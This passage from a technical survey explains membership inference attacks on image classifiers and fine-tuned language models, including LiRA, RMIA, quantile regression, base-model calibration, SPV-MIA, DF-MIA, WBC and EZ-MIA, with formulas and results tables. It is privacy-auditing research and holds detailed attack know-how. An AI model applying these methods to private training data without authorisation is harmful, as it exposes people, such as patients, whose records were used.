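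| Plus normal distributions | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Plus queries on flipped and shifted copies | 7.1% | 8.4% |

Changing the scale of the score more than tripled detection in the offline attack, but the AUC stayed between 0.68 and 0.72 across the different scales. The copies in the last row help because the target had trained on flipped and shifted versions of its images. Two queries per image gave most of the benefit.

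In 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with 256 shadow models. It identified 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.4% for Watson and colleagues' method at the same FPR. The two methods were much closer on a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia sentences, where LiRA identified 1.4% of members and Watson and colleagues' method identified 1.1%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* later reported 10.3% on CIFAR-10 for online LiRA, 3.3% for offline LiRA and 0.1% for a single loss threshold.

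A CIFAR-10 classifier took six minutes to train, so training 256 of them takes about 26 hours of computing. An auditor can reuse the same 256 models for every example in the dataset, which makes the attack practical. For a large model, even one extra training run may require too much computing.

### Comparison with random examples

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed RMIA, the robust membership inference attack, for an attacker with few reference models. It first computes how much more probability the target gives to the correct label than reference models do:

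α(x) = p_target(x) / average of p_reference(x).

It then computes the same ratio for many random examples z from the population, which the target is assumed not to have trained on, and counts how many of them x beats:

score(x) = share of z for which α(x)/α(z) ≥ γ.

The constant γ is at least 1. Suppose the target gives an image's label a probability of 0.9 and the reference models give it 0.6 on average, so α = 1.5. If γ = 1 and 995 of 1,000 population images have a ratio of 1.5 or less, the image scores 0.995.

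The full version of RMIA averages an example's probability over equal numbers of IN and OUT models. The offline version trains only OUT models and scales up their average probability, because training on an example usually raises its probability.

With a single unadjusted reference model, the logarithm of α(x) is exactly the calibrated loss of Watson and colleagues. RMIA also compares each candidate with population examples. If the attacker uses the same population for every candidate, the score never falls as α(x) rises, so the comparison can create ties but cannot rank one candidate above another that has a higher α. Hayes and colleagues found nearly the same AUC with and without it. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) credits this comparison for RMIA's strength when reference models are few, but RMIA's advantage over LiRA more likely comes from not having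 to estimate a variance for each example.

The comparison lets the attacker set a usable threshold without any known members. With γ = 1, flagging only candidates that beat at least 99.9% of the population gives an expected FPR of 0.1%. This requires a population of at least 1,000 examples, and an FPR of 0.001% would require 100,000.

### Predicting the threshold directly

Quantile regression sets a threshold for each example without training models that imitate the target. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) collect examples that the target did not train on and record the target's confidence score s on each. They then train a separate model to predict, from an example, a threshold q that only a share α of similar non-members would exceed. (Here α is the intended FPR, not RMIA's ratio.) A candidate whose confidence reaches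 its predicted threshold counts as a member.

The training objective is the pinball loss:

max{α(q − s), (1 − α)(s − q)}.

For α = 0.1%, the penalty for setting the threshold too low is 999 times the penalty for setting it too high by the same amount. The average penalty is lowest when 99.9% of scores lie below q. Bertran and colleagues prove that the attack then has the intended FPR on average over non-members, if the model minimises the expected penalty and can shift all its predictions by a constant. The guarantee does not cover every individual example, so an unusual non-member can still be much more likely than a typical one to be falsely identified as a member.

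The attacker needs only query access to the model and a supply of non-members. One attack on a CIFAR classifier took about 30 minutes on a GPU, or four hours including the search for good training settings. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the attack took 16 hours, or 128 hours with the search.

Quantile regression's results depended heavily on the amount of data. At 0.1% FPR on ImageNet, with equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision was 99.6%, against 98.7% for LiRA with eight shadow models. These figures imply that quantile regression caught about 28% of members and LiRA about 8%. On CIFAR-10, LiRA did better, with a precision of 93.7% against 64.5%, which implies that it caught about 1.5% of members and quantile regression about 0.2%. Bertran and colleagues suspect that 25,000 non-members were too few to train a good predictor. They also found that the attack with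 the lowest pinball loss on public data was always the best, so an attacker can compare methods without knowing any members.

The ImageNet result did not hold for other target models. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the same attack on their own ImageNet classifiers, it identified 0.06% of members at a 0.01% false positive rate. That was still more than LiRA identified with up to four reference models.

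### How many reference models an attack needs

Zarifzadeh and colleagues varied the number of reference models on CIFAR-100. The table shows detection at 0.01% FPR, which is stricter than the setting used for the LiRA results above.

| Reference models | Offline LiRA | Online LiRA | Offline RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | – | 2.1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| 127, all OUT | 2.5% | – | 11.5% |
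| 254, half IN and half OUT | – | 10.9% | – |

RMIA's AUC rose only from 0.87 with one reference model to 0.91 with 127, while its detection rate rose more than fivefold. The worked example shows the same pattern. An auditor who used the AUC to decide when to stop adding reference models would stop too early.

LiRA needs many models to match RMIA. With 254 models, online RMIA detected 11.4% of members and LiRA 10.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between target models. The offline comparison is less settled. Carlini and colleagues reported that running LiRA offline reduced detection at 0.1% FPR by at most 20%, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues got far weaker results with the published code and noted that other researchers had too.

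RMIA's advantage also disappeared on fine-tuned models. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested the attacks on classifiers fine-tuned with either 16 or 1,024 examples per class. RMIA was less sensitive to the number of shadow models, but it never did better than LiRA, and the performance of both levelled off at about 64 models. Fine-tuning 64 models takes much less compute than pretraining 64, so LiRA is a realistic choice for auditing a small fine-tuned model.

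Detection at very low false-positive rates may keep improving beyond that point. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) ran LiRA on image classifiers with 8 to 64 reference models and found that detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate grew roughly with the logarithm of their number. Extrapolating from the fitted curve suggests that going from 128 to 256 models would raise detection by a further 17%.

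### Strong attacks on language models

Hayes and colleagues carried out the largest test of these methods on language models. Much of it used a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass over seven million web texts. They ran LiRA on each text's average loss. When they instead used a signal based on the model's logits, its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, the AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.576. The best scale for an image classifier is therefore not necessarily the best for text.

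More reference models helped here too, with diminishing returns. LiRA's AUC rose by 13% from one reference model to eight, by another 8% from 8 to 64, and by 0.2% from 128 to 256. RMIA had a higher AUC than LiRA with four reference models (0.643 against 0.594), but a lower one with 64 (0.658 against 0.678).

At very low FPRs, RMIA was also limited by the size of its population. On a smaller model, with 10,000 population texts, its scores were too coarse to separate the most confident cases. A population of 300,000 allowed useful detection at FPRs as low as one in a million, but it required 300,000 comparisons for each candidate, and online LiRA still detected more members. When the attacker had only OUT models, about 64 per text, RMIA outperformed LiRA both on AUC and at low FPRs.

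The results for individual texts were unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of nearly 17 million texts and attacked each model. The membership probability that LiRA assigned to a given member had an average standard deviation of 0.14 across target models, while the mean over all members was only 0.54. LiRA would therefore classify many texts differently if the developer retrained the model with a different random seed. Texts were easier to detect if they came late in training, were long or contained unusual words.

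Detecting a member did not mean that the model could reproduce the text. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to continue with the next 50. Even for the most exposed member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating those next 50 tokens.

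The experiment closest to fine-tuning trained models with repeated passes over a smaller dataset of about 524,000 texts. The AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and it approached 1 after 13. These models started from random weights, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a fine-tuned model.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what attacks that need less compute can achieve. That holds for attacks that use the same information as LiRA, which used one average loss per text. An attacker with individual token probabilities or gradients has more information.

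### When the reference models do not match the target

All of these attacks except quantile regression assume that the reference models behave as the target would have behaved without the example. If they do not, the calibrated loss becomes

calibrated score = effect of membership + mismatch + training noise,

where the mismatch is the difference between the reference models' expected loss on the example and the loss the target would have had without training on it.

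A mismatch that is the same for every example doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the FPR at a given threshold. In the worked example with exactly known difficulty, a threshold of 0.62 gives an FPR of 0.1%. If the reference models are slightly worse than the target and their losses are all 0.3 too high, non-members score 0.3 on average instead of zero, and the same threshold flags 5.6% of them as members.

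A mismatch that varies between examples makes the ranking less accurate. If it has a standard deviation of 0.3, detection at 0.1% FPR falls from 28% to about 4%, even with unlimited reference models, because averaging over the models removes their training noise but leaves any error they all share.

The reference models need training data similar to the target's, but they don't need the target's own data. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack performed no worse when the reference models' training images came from the same source as the target's but did not overlap with them. When the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the reference models on ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object, detection at low FPRs fell. The AUC rose considerably, which they could not explain. In a similar test by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, every attack got worse, and with two reference models RMIA's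 AUC was up to 25% higher than LiRA's.

The mismatch can also come from the candidates. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues drew members from CIFAR-10 but non-members from a different image collection, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, even with 127 reference models.

For fine-tuned models, the most dangerous mismatch between the target's training data and the reference models' is a difference in subject. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on cancer notes, and the attacker's reference models were trained on general medical notes. The target will have a lower loss than the references on nearly any cancer note, whether or not it was in the training data. A test that uses only cancer notes would not reveal the problem, because fine-tuning lowers the loss on members and non-members alike. But an attacker who searches a mixed archive would mistake cancer notes in general for members.

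**Architecture and training recipe.** Small differences in architecture between the shadow models and the target matter little. Carlini and colleagues attacked a ready-made CIFAR-10 classifier with shadow models from the same family but of a different depth, and detection at 0.1% FPR fell from 5% to 4%. Bertran and colleagues, using four shadow models, also found that small differences did little harm, but large ones sharply reduced precision. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, made almost no difference in Carlini and colleagues' tests. Wrong guesses about data augmentation, the flips and shifts the developer applied to the training images, weakened the attack most. Augmentation changes how closely a model fits its training images, and in this attack it also determined which altered copies the attacker sent to the target.

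## Choosing a reference for a fine-tuned language model

Developers usually fine-tune a public base model, so an attacker can often download that model and use it as the reference for the target. The base model has not been trained on the private data, but it also has not learned the subject of that data. A model fine-tuned on similar texts has learned the subject, but the attacker must find those texts and pay for the training.

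### What each reference removes

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on a text in two ways. The model learns the vocabulary, format and style of the domain, which helps with every text of that kind, and it learns something extra about the texts it trained on. An OUT model fine-tuned on similar data separates the two effects:

base loss − target loss = (base loss − OUT loss) + (OUT loss − target loss).

The first bracket is the domain part. The second is the membership part, which is zero for a non-member apart from training noise. An attacker who uses the base model as the reference measures the sum of both parts, while one who has a good OUT model measures only the membership part.

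Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for three passes over 10,000 educational texts, then compared 10,000 members with 10,000 non-members from the same source. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on non-members. Since the two groups match, domain learning should account for about 0.331 of the drop in both, which leaves 0.062 for membership, or about a sixth of the members' drop. Chen and colleagues call the base model the most principled reference because it best isolates memorisation, but by their own figures, most of the members' drop from the base model's loss comes from domain learning.

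The domain part does harm because a text full of specialist terms gains more from domain learning than one in plain language. The invented losses below are for a model fine-tuned on hospital documents.

| Text | Member? | Base loss | OUT loss | Target loss | Base − target | OUT − target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letter A | Yes | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain letter B | No | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
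| Ward note A | Yes | 3.60 | 2.40 | 2.10 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Ward note B | No | 3.60 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0 |

The OUT model separates members from non-members perfectly. The raw target loss gets one pair wrong, because plain letter B has a lower loss than ward note A. Calibrating with the base model fixes that pair but gets another wrong, because ward note B, a non-member, scores three times as high as plain letter A. Calibration with the base model therefore moves the false alarms from easy texts to texts typical of the domain.

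Subtracting the base loss can even make the scores of non-members more spread out. If b is the slope of a line that predicts the target loss from the base loss, then

variance of (target loss − base loss) = variance of target loss + (1 − 2b) × variance of base loss.

Subtraction therefore reduces the spread only if b is greater than one half. In the table, the base losses of the two non-members differ by 1.70 and their target losses by 0.70, so the slope is about 0.4. Subtraction then increases the difference between their scores from 0.70 to 1.00. A slope below one half is likely when fine-tuning has made texts of very different initial difficulty almost equally easy.

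The base model also has two advantages as a reference. First, the target began as an exact copy of it, so only one fine-tuning run contributes noise, whereas an OUT model adds the noise of a second run. Second, both models carry what the base model learned from the pretraining data. A famous speech may have a low loss under the target because the base model had already learned it, and subtracting the base model's loss prevents this from looking like membership in the fine-tuning set. A reference built on a different base model may not have been trained on the speech.

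### Calibrating with the base model

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trace base-model calibration to two 2022 papers by Mireshghallah and colleagues, one on attacks against masked language models and the other on attacks against autoregressive models. Later papers often call the method LiRA or LiRA-Base, but it uses a single reference model and takes the difference between the target's loss and the reference's, without estimating any distributions.

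Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, extended the idea to other scores:

calibrated score = score under the target − score under the base model,

where a higher score suggests membership. They tested fifteen attacks: eight scores that use only the target, versions of six of these calibrated with the base model, and SPV-MIA, Fu and colleagues' attack, which trains its own reference. The attacker has the weights of both models. This is realistic for a published LoRA model, which cannot run without its base and usually names it.

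The targets were GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). Ran and colleagues fine-tuned each with LoRA for three passes over one of three datasets: AG News (articles to sort into four classes), OAsst (conversations with a chatbot) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The training sets held 8,000 to 10,000 examples, and each test used 512 members and 512 non-members drawn at random from the same dataset. The table gives the AUC for Llama-2, first without and then with the base model.

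| Score | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.583 | 0.600 → 0.609 |
| zlib | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.575 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.613 → 0.718 | 0.500 → 0.646 | 0.551 → 0.646 |
| Min-K% | 0.664 → 0.731 | 0.550 → 0.595 | 0.635 → 0.674 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |
| MoPe | 0.635 → 0.731 | 0.508 → 0.561 | 0.560 → 0.640 |
| Gradient norm, parameters | 0.669 | 0.546 | 0.600 |
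| Gradient norm, input embeddings | 0.650 → 0.679 | 0.567 → 0.588 | 0.624 → 0.613 |

MoPe adds random noise to the model's parameters and measures how much the loss on the text rises. The zlib score already includes its own correction. The parameter gradient has no calibrated version because Ran and colleagues compute it with respect to the LoRA matrices, which the base model lacks.

Calibration raised the AUC in 17 of the 18 comparisons on Llama-2, and in 46 of 54 across all three models. Six of the eight exceptions involve the gradient over input embeddings. The overall pattern is clear, but many of the individual gains are uncertain because an AUC near 0.6 or 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 with 512 texts in each group.

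The neighbourhood attack improved most, probably because a clumsy replacement word also raises the loss under the base model, so the subtraction cancels much of the resulting error. The plain loss gained less than 0.01 on MedQA with every model. Subtracting the base model's loss there seems to have added about as much variation from domain learning as it removed from general difficulty.

More training can also make calibration harmful. When Ran and colleagues extended training to ten passes, the best AUC approached 1 for some models. On OAsst, base-model calibration did better at first, but uncalibrated scores overtook it as overfitting increased. The formula above suggests that this happens because the raw loss already separates members from non-members once the target's loss on most members is close to zero. The difference between base and target loss on a member then mostly reflects how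 hard the text was before fine-tuning.

### Text generated by the target

An attacker who lacks similar texts can ask the target to write some. SPV-MIA does this in three steps:

1. Take short extracts from a public dataset in roughly the same field, and have the target continue each one.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the continuations.
3. Compare the target with this reference on each candidate.

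The target has learned the private domain, so the text it generates should resemble the private texts, and a reference model trained on that text should learn the domain too. The attacker must be able to generate text from the target, read its probabilities and fine-tune the base model. Fu and colleagues generated 10,000 texts of 128 tokens each and trained the reference on them for four passes. The target may reproduce some of its training texts word for word. The reference would then learn those texts too, and the subtraction would remove part of the evidence that they were in the training data.

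The attack also replaces the plain loss with a variant of the neighbourhood score. It compares the probability of the text, p(x), with the average over N pairs of altered copies:

variation(x) = p(x) − (1/2N) Σ [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻)].

The final score is the variation under the target minus the variation under the reference. Fu and colleagues expect a member to be at a small local peak of probability. The two copies in a pair, x⁺ and x⁻, lie on opposite sides of the original, so if the probability only slopes in one direction, the higher copy offsets the lower one and the score stays near zero. A language model makes x⁺ by replacing 20% of the tokens. The attacker makes x⁻ by finding tokens whose internal representations differ from the originals in the opposite direction.

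Fu and colleagues tested SPV-MIA on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and three datasets: Wikipedia articles, AG News and XSum (BBC news articles). Averaged over the twelve combinations, the attack detected 46.9% of members at 1% FPR. Loss calibrated with a model tuned on public data from the same field detected 13.9%, loss calibrated with the base model 10.5%, and raw loss 1.2%. At 0.1% FPR, SPV-MIA still detected 28.8%, but with 1,000 non-members that figure depends on a single false positive.

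Nearly all of the improvement came from the reference. The full attack had an AUC of 0.903 on AG News with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Removing the reference lowered this to 0.641, while removing the altered copies lowered it only to 0.885. Using prompts taken from text on an unrelated subject lowered the AUC by at most 3.6%, and 1,000 generated texts worked about as well as 10,000.

Fu and colleagues trained their targets for ten passes, but they used early stopping, and the targets do not look badly overfitted. On Wikipedia text, LLaMA's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 7.00 on training texts and 7.43 on test texts. Ran and colleagues object that ten passes make a model so easy to attack that many methods would do equally well, but the attacks that Fu and colleagues compared did not do equally well. The raw loss had an AUC of 0.580 on LLaMA and AG News, lower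 than the 0.648 that Ran and colleagues obtained on Llama-2 after only three passes.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the size of the gain, which is a more serious problem. Ran and colleagues built references from generated text for AG News and found them generally less effective than the base model. On three of Chen and colleagues' datasets, SPV-MIA had AUCs of 0.695, 0.760 and 0.763. Subtracting the base model's loss gave 0.692, 0.742 and 0.719, and dividing by it gave 0.703, 0.781 and 0.769. At 1% FPR, SPV-MIA detected between 4.9% and 7.7% of members, about the same as the two simpler methods. Generated text is a reasonable substitute when an attacker has no similar data, but an auditor should not count on the detection rates in the original paper.

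### The candidates themselves

The pool of candidates under test is another source of similar text, since its non-members may come from the same distribution as the private data. In *DF-MIA*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the base model on this pool and use the result as the reference.

A reference can be trained on texts whose membership is unknown. Suppose that training any model on a text lowers that model's loss on the text by 0.3. The scores below are the reference loss minus the target loss, ignoring noise.

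| Reference trained on | Member's score | Non-member's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other texts from the same domain | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All candidates equally | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Non-member candidates only | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Training the reference model on every candidate lowers all the scores but leaves the gap between members and non-members unchanged. If the attacker could train it only on the non-members, the gap would double.

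The method is therefore designed to favour likely non-members. It first runs a simpler attack, by default the neighbourhood attack. Candidates that look less like members get higher weights and are copied into the reference dataset more often. Huang and colleagues expanded a pool of 2,000 candidates to 30,000 training examples this way. Some hard members also look like non-members, so the method replaces words in the highest-weighted half of the examples to make it harder for the reference model to learn those members exactly.

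On GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on AG News, the neighbourhood attack alone detected 2.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and the full method detected 9.8%. The full method detected 2.7% without the extra copies and 9.6% without the word replacements, so the weighting matters far more at low false-positive rates. Across three models and three datasets, DF-MIA detected 5.8% to 26.9% of members. A reference tuned on public data from a similar distribution detected 3.0% to 11.3%, and it detected fewer than DF-MIA in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

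Huang and colleagues call the method distribution-free because it assumes nothing about the private data. Lu and colleagues reply that using the test samples as reference data is a strong assumption and could bias the evaluation. The attacker needs a large pool with many non-members that resemble the members. A benchmark supplies such a pool by design, but someone who wants to check one patient's record does not have one. Each score also depends on which other texts are in the pool, and a new pool requires another training run.

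### Base model or similar data

Ran and colleagues compared three references on AG News: the base model, a model fine-tuned on TLDR News, which is a similar collection, and a model fine-tuned on text that the target generated from TLDR News prompts. The base model generally gave the highest AUC. The strongest attack was Min-K%++ calibrated with the base model. With either of the other two references, Min-K%++ did worse than with no reference. They concluded that the base model is the most effective and most convenient reference.

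In other experiments, a tuned reference usually did better than the base model. Fu and colleagues calibrated the plain loss with the base model and with a model tuned on public data, and the tuned model did better in all twelve combinations of target and dataset, by AUC and at 1% FPR. Huang and colleagues found the same in all nine of theirs. Lu and colleagues tuned their reference on held-out texts from the same dataset as the target's. As the table shows, it had a higher AUC than the base model in all nine of their combinations and did better at 1% FPR in six. The last column uses the same held-out data with a score based on altered copies. Lu and colleagues label it SPV-MIA, although the target did not generate the reference data.

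| Target and dataset | Raw loss | Base model | Held-out data | Held-out data, altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, HealthCareMagic | 4.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama Instruct, MedInstruct | 26.6% | 7.8% | 16.6% | 48.6% |
| Llama Instruct, CNN-DM | 8.8% | 35.4% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama, HealthCareMagic | 2.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Llama, MedInstruct | 25.6% | 8.2% | 14.2% | 60.8% |
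| Llama, CNN-DM | 3.4% | 27.0% | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Pythia, HealthCareMagic | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Pythia, MedInstruct | 16.8% | 24.4% | 41.4% | 37.4% |
| Pythia, CNN-DM | 2.0% | 19.1% | 39.0% | 53.1% |

How closely the reference data match the private data explains part of the disagreement. Held-out texts from the same dataset match the private texts in subject, style and format, while TLDR News matches AG News mainly in subject. Fu and colleagues found that the AUC fell steadily as they moved from reference data with an identical distribution to data from the same field and then to unrelated data. The choice of metric does not explain the disagreement, since Ran and colleagues used AUC and similar data gave better results by that measure too in the other three papers.

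But Fu and colleagues, using the same pair of datasets as Ran and colleagues, got a higher average AUC with the model tuned on TLDR News (0.707) than with the base model (0.648) when the targets were trained on AG News. Two differences between the experiments may matter. Ran and colleagues put each article inside a fixed instruction with a class label at the end, and a reference tuned on TLDR News would not have learned that template unless its texts had the same format. Ran and colleagues' overall ranking also depends heavily on Min-K%++, whereas Fu and colleagues calibrated the loss, and the best reference for one score may not be the best for another.

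For the loss signal, the evidence favours a reference model tuned on closely matching data. The base model is a sensible default when the attacker has no such data, but it can do worse than no reference. On MedInstruct with the instruction-following Llama, calibrating with the base model cut detection from 133 members (26.6%) to 39 (7.8%). The AUC fell only from 0.907 to 0.885, so an auditor who checked only the AUC would hardly notice the drop in detection.

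Domain learning could produce this pattern. At 1% FPR, the five highest-scoring non-members set the threshold, and these could be the answers that gained most from learning the dataset's format and style. But the held-out reference had learned the same domain, and subtracting its loss still detected fewer members than the raw loss on both Llama models. Lu and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know the target's architecture, so they built this reference from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fifth the size of Llama. Its loss may have been a poor measure of how difficult some answers were. Subtraction may also have given high scores to some hard non-members that a high raw loss had ruled out. The same reference data were still useful with altered copies, which gave detection rates of 48.6% and 60.8%.

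The HealthCareMagic results are harder to explain. The held-out reference raised the AUC from 0.770 to 0.870 on the instruction-following Llama, but it detected only six of the 500 members at 1% FPR, and guessing would detect five. The base model detected nine, so its three wins on this dataset come down to a few texts, and both attacks barely work. The held-out reference must have ranked typical members well but given a few non-members extremely high scores. In a separate test with rank-32 LoRA, a reference model again raised the AUC, from 0.623 to 0.762, and lowered detection, from 3.0% to 1.2%. An auditor should therefore compare references at the false-positive rate that the audit will use.

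## Comparing target and reference token by token

At a low false-positive rate, a few non-members with extreme scores can force a threshold so strict that the attack misses most members. When the score is an average over all the tokens in a text, one or two words can make it extreme. Several recent attacks therefore compare the target with its base model at each token and limit how much any one token can contribute to the score.

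### What the average hides

A token's drop is the base model's loss on that token minus the target's loss. It is positive if fine-tuning made the token easier to predict and negative if harder. Calibrating the loss with the base model is equivalent to averaging the drops over the text.

In the educational texts that Chen and colleagues used with Pythia, the average drop was only 0.062 larger for members than for non-members. They examined the drops of more than 10 million tokens. Most were close to zero, and a few were very large. About 1.8% of members' tokens were more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution.

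The largest drops are weak evidence of membership, since they were about as common in non-members as in members. They come mainly from domain words, which recur throughout the fine-tuning set, so the target learns them from many texts. A drop of 4 means that a word's probability rose about 55-fold, for example from 1% to 55%. The average difference of 0.062 adds up to only 6.2 over a text of 100 tokens, so two extra domain words with drops of 4 would give a typical non-member a higher average than a typical member.

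Members and non-members differed most clearly in the tokens that fine-tuning had made harder to predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the target raises the probability of domain words, it must lower the probability of others. In a member, training on the text itself partly offsets this effect, so fewer tokens become much harder to predict. In an average over all tokens, the large drops in loss on domain words easily hide this difference.

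### Voting in windows

Chen and colleagues' attack, WBC (window-based comparison), replaces the average with a vote:

1. Compute the drop of every token.
2. Slide a window of w neighbouring tokens along the text, one token at a time. A text of n tokens has n − w + 1 windows.
3. Add up the drops in each window. A positive total counts as one vote for membership, whatever its size.
4. Divide the number of votes by the number of windows.
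5. Repeat this for ten window lengths between 2 and 40 tokens, and average the ten results.

The lengths grow by a roughly constant factor (2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11, 15, 21, 29 and 40), so most are short.

The invented drops below are for two texts of ten tokens. The sixth token of the non-member is a domain word.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
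| Member | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Non-member | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 4.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.31 |

The non-member has three times the member's average, entirely because of one word. The vote puts the texts in the right order at every window length:

| Window length | Member's votes | Non-member's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
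| 2 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Averaged over window lengths of 2 to 4, the member scores 0.93 and the non-member 0.39. Single tokens are noisy, and summing two or three lets small rises and falls cancel out. But the domain word outweighs the other tokens in every window that contains it, and it falls in more windows as they get longer. The gap between the two texts is therefore widest at a length of three. On Chen and colleagues' real data, windows of three or four tokens generally worked best.

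Whether a vote beats an average depends on how heavy the tails are. For independent observations, the standard comparison is

relative efficiency = 4 × f(0)² × variance,

where f(0) is the density at the centre of the distribution. A value of 2 means that the vote needs half as many observations as the average to be equally reliable. For a normal distribution the value is 0.64, so averaging is better. Extreme values raise the variance but hardly change the density at the centre, which favours the vote. Chen and colleagues estimate a value of 2 to 5 for their data. This is only a rough guide, because overlapping windows share tokens and are not independent.

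The windows do not seem to work by finding memorised passages. Chen and colleagues measured the spacing between tokens with extreme drops and found that it almost exactly matched random placement. If the membership signal is scattered in the same way, groups of randomly chosen tokens should work about as well as neighbouring ones.

### WBC's results

Chen and colleagues tested WBC on eleven datasets. Six contained text written by a language model, such as textbook passages and stories. The other five were Wikipedia articles, BBC news, other news articles, Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. Each test had 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, all at least 512 tokens long. They report an average AUC of 0.839 and a detection rate of 14.6% at 1% FPR for WBC, compared with 0.754 and 5.2% for the best of thirteen earlier attacks.

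The AUC comparison may slightly overstate WBC's advantage. The figure of 0.754 for the best earlier attack, which divides the target's average loss by the base model's, is an average over only the six synthetic datasets. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues compare it with an average of 0.826 for WBC.

They also removed parts of the attack one at a time on the educational texts.

| Version | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR |
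|---|---|---|
| Full WBC | 0.837 | 14.6% |
| Windows of four tokens only | 0.834 | 12.6% |
| Windows that do not overlap | 0.804 | 7.2% |
| Size of each window's total used instead of a vote | 0.705 | 5.1% |
| No reference model | 0.569 | 1.8% |

Without the vote, WBC is almost the same as calibrating the average loss, because averaging the window totals counts nearly every token equally often. The results of this version were close to those of subtracting the base model's loss, which had an AUC of 0.692 and detected 4.5% of members. Using only windows of 18 tokens or more gave an AUC of 0.784 but detected almost no members at 1% FPR.

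WBC needs long texts. When Chen and colleagues cut the texts to 64 tokens, detection at 1% FPR fell to 1.9% and the AUC fell to 0.606. A short clinical note or chat message may therefore contain too few windows for the vote to work.

WBC also works much better when the reference is the exact base model. With a Pythia model half the target's size as the reference, WBC's detection fell from 14.6% to 7.7%, while the loss ratio's fell only from 3.7% to 3.4%. With GPT-J, a model from a different family, WBC detected 4.4% and the loss ratio 3.8%. A substitute reference differs from the true base model in small ways at nearly every token. These differences can largely cancel in an average, but they change the outcome of many close votes.

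### Tokens that the target gets wrong

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, discard part of the text instead. Their attack, EZ-MIA, uses only the error positions, where the target's most likely next token is not the one that actually follows. It runs the text once through the target and once through the base model, then computes

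score = P/N,

where P is the sum of the positive drops at the error positions and N is the sum of the negative ones, ignoring their sign. A score of 3 means that log probabilities rose three times as much as they fell. Multiplying every drop by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so a text does not score higher merely because its probabilities are volatile.

Suppose the target's top guess is wrong at tokens 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of both texts above. For the member, P = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8 and N = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the score is 2.0. For the non-member, P = 0.2 and N = 0.7, so the score is 0.29. The domain word doesn't count towards the non-member's score because the target now predicts it correctly. If the target still got that word wrong, P would be 4.2 and the score would rise to 6.0. EZ-MIA thus ignores domain words that the target has learned well, but a large drop at an error position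 can still inflate a non-member's score.

**The gradient argument.** Ilić and colleagues explain the choice of positions by how training works. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, a training step pushes its raw score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.98 when p is 0.02. For a small step of size η applied directly to the raw scores, the correct token's log probability rises by about

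η × [(1 − p)² + sum of the squared probabilities of all other tokens].

This is at most 0.005η when p is 0.95 and at least 0.96η when p is 0.02, so the harder token gains at least 190 times as much. Only members are trained on directly, so the probabilities of a non-member's tokens change only through what the target learns from other texts. The calculation is idealised, because real training adjusts weights that affect every token at once.

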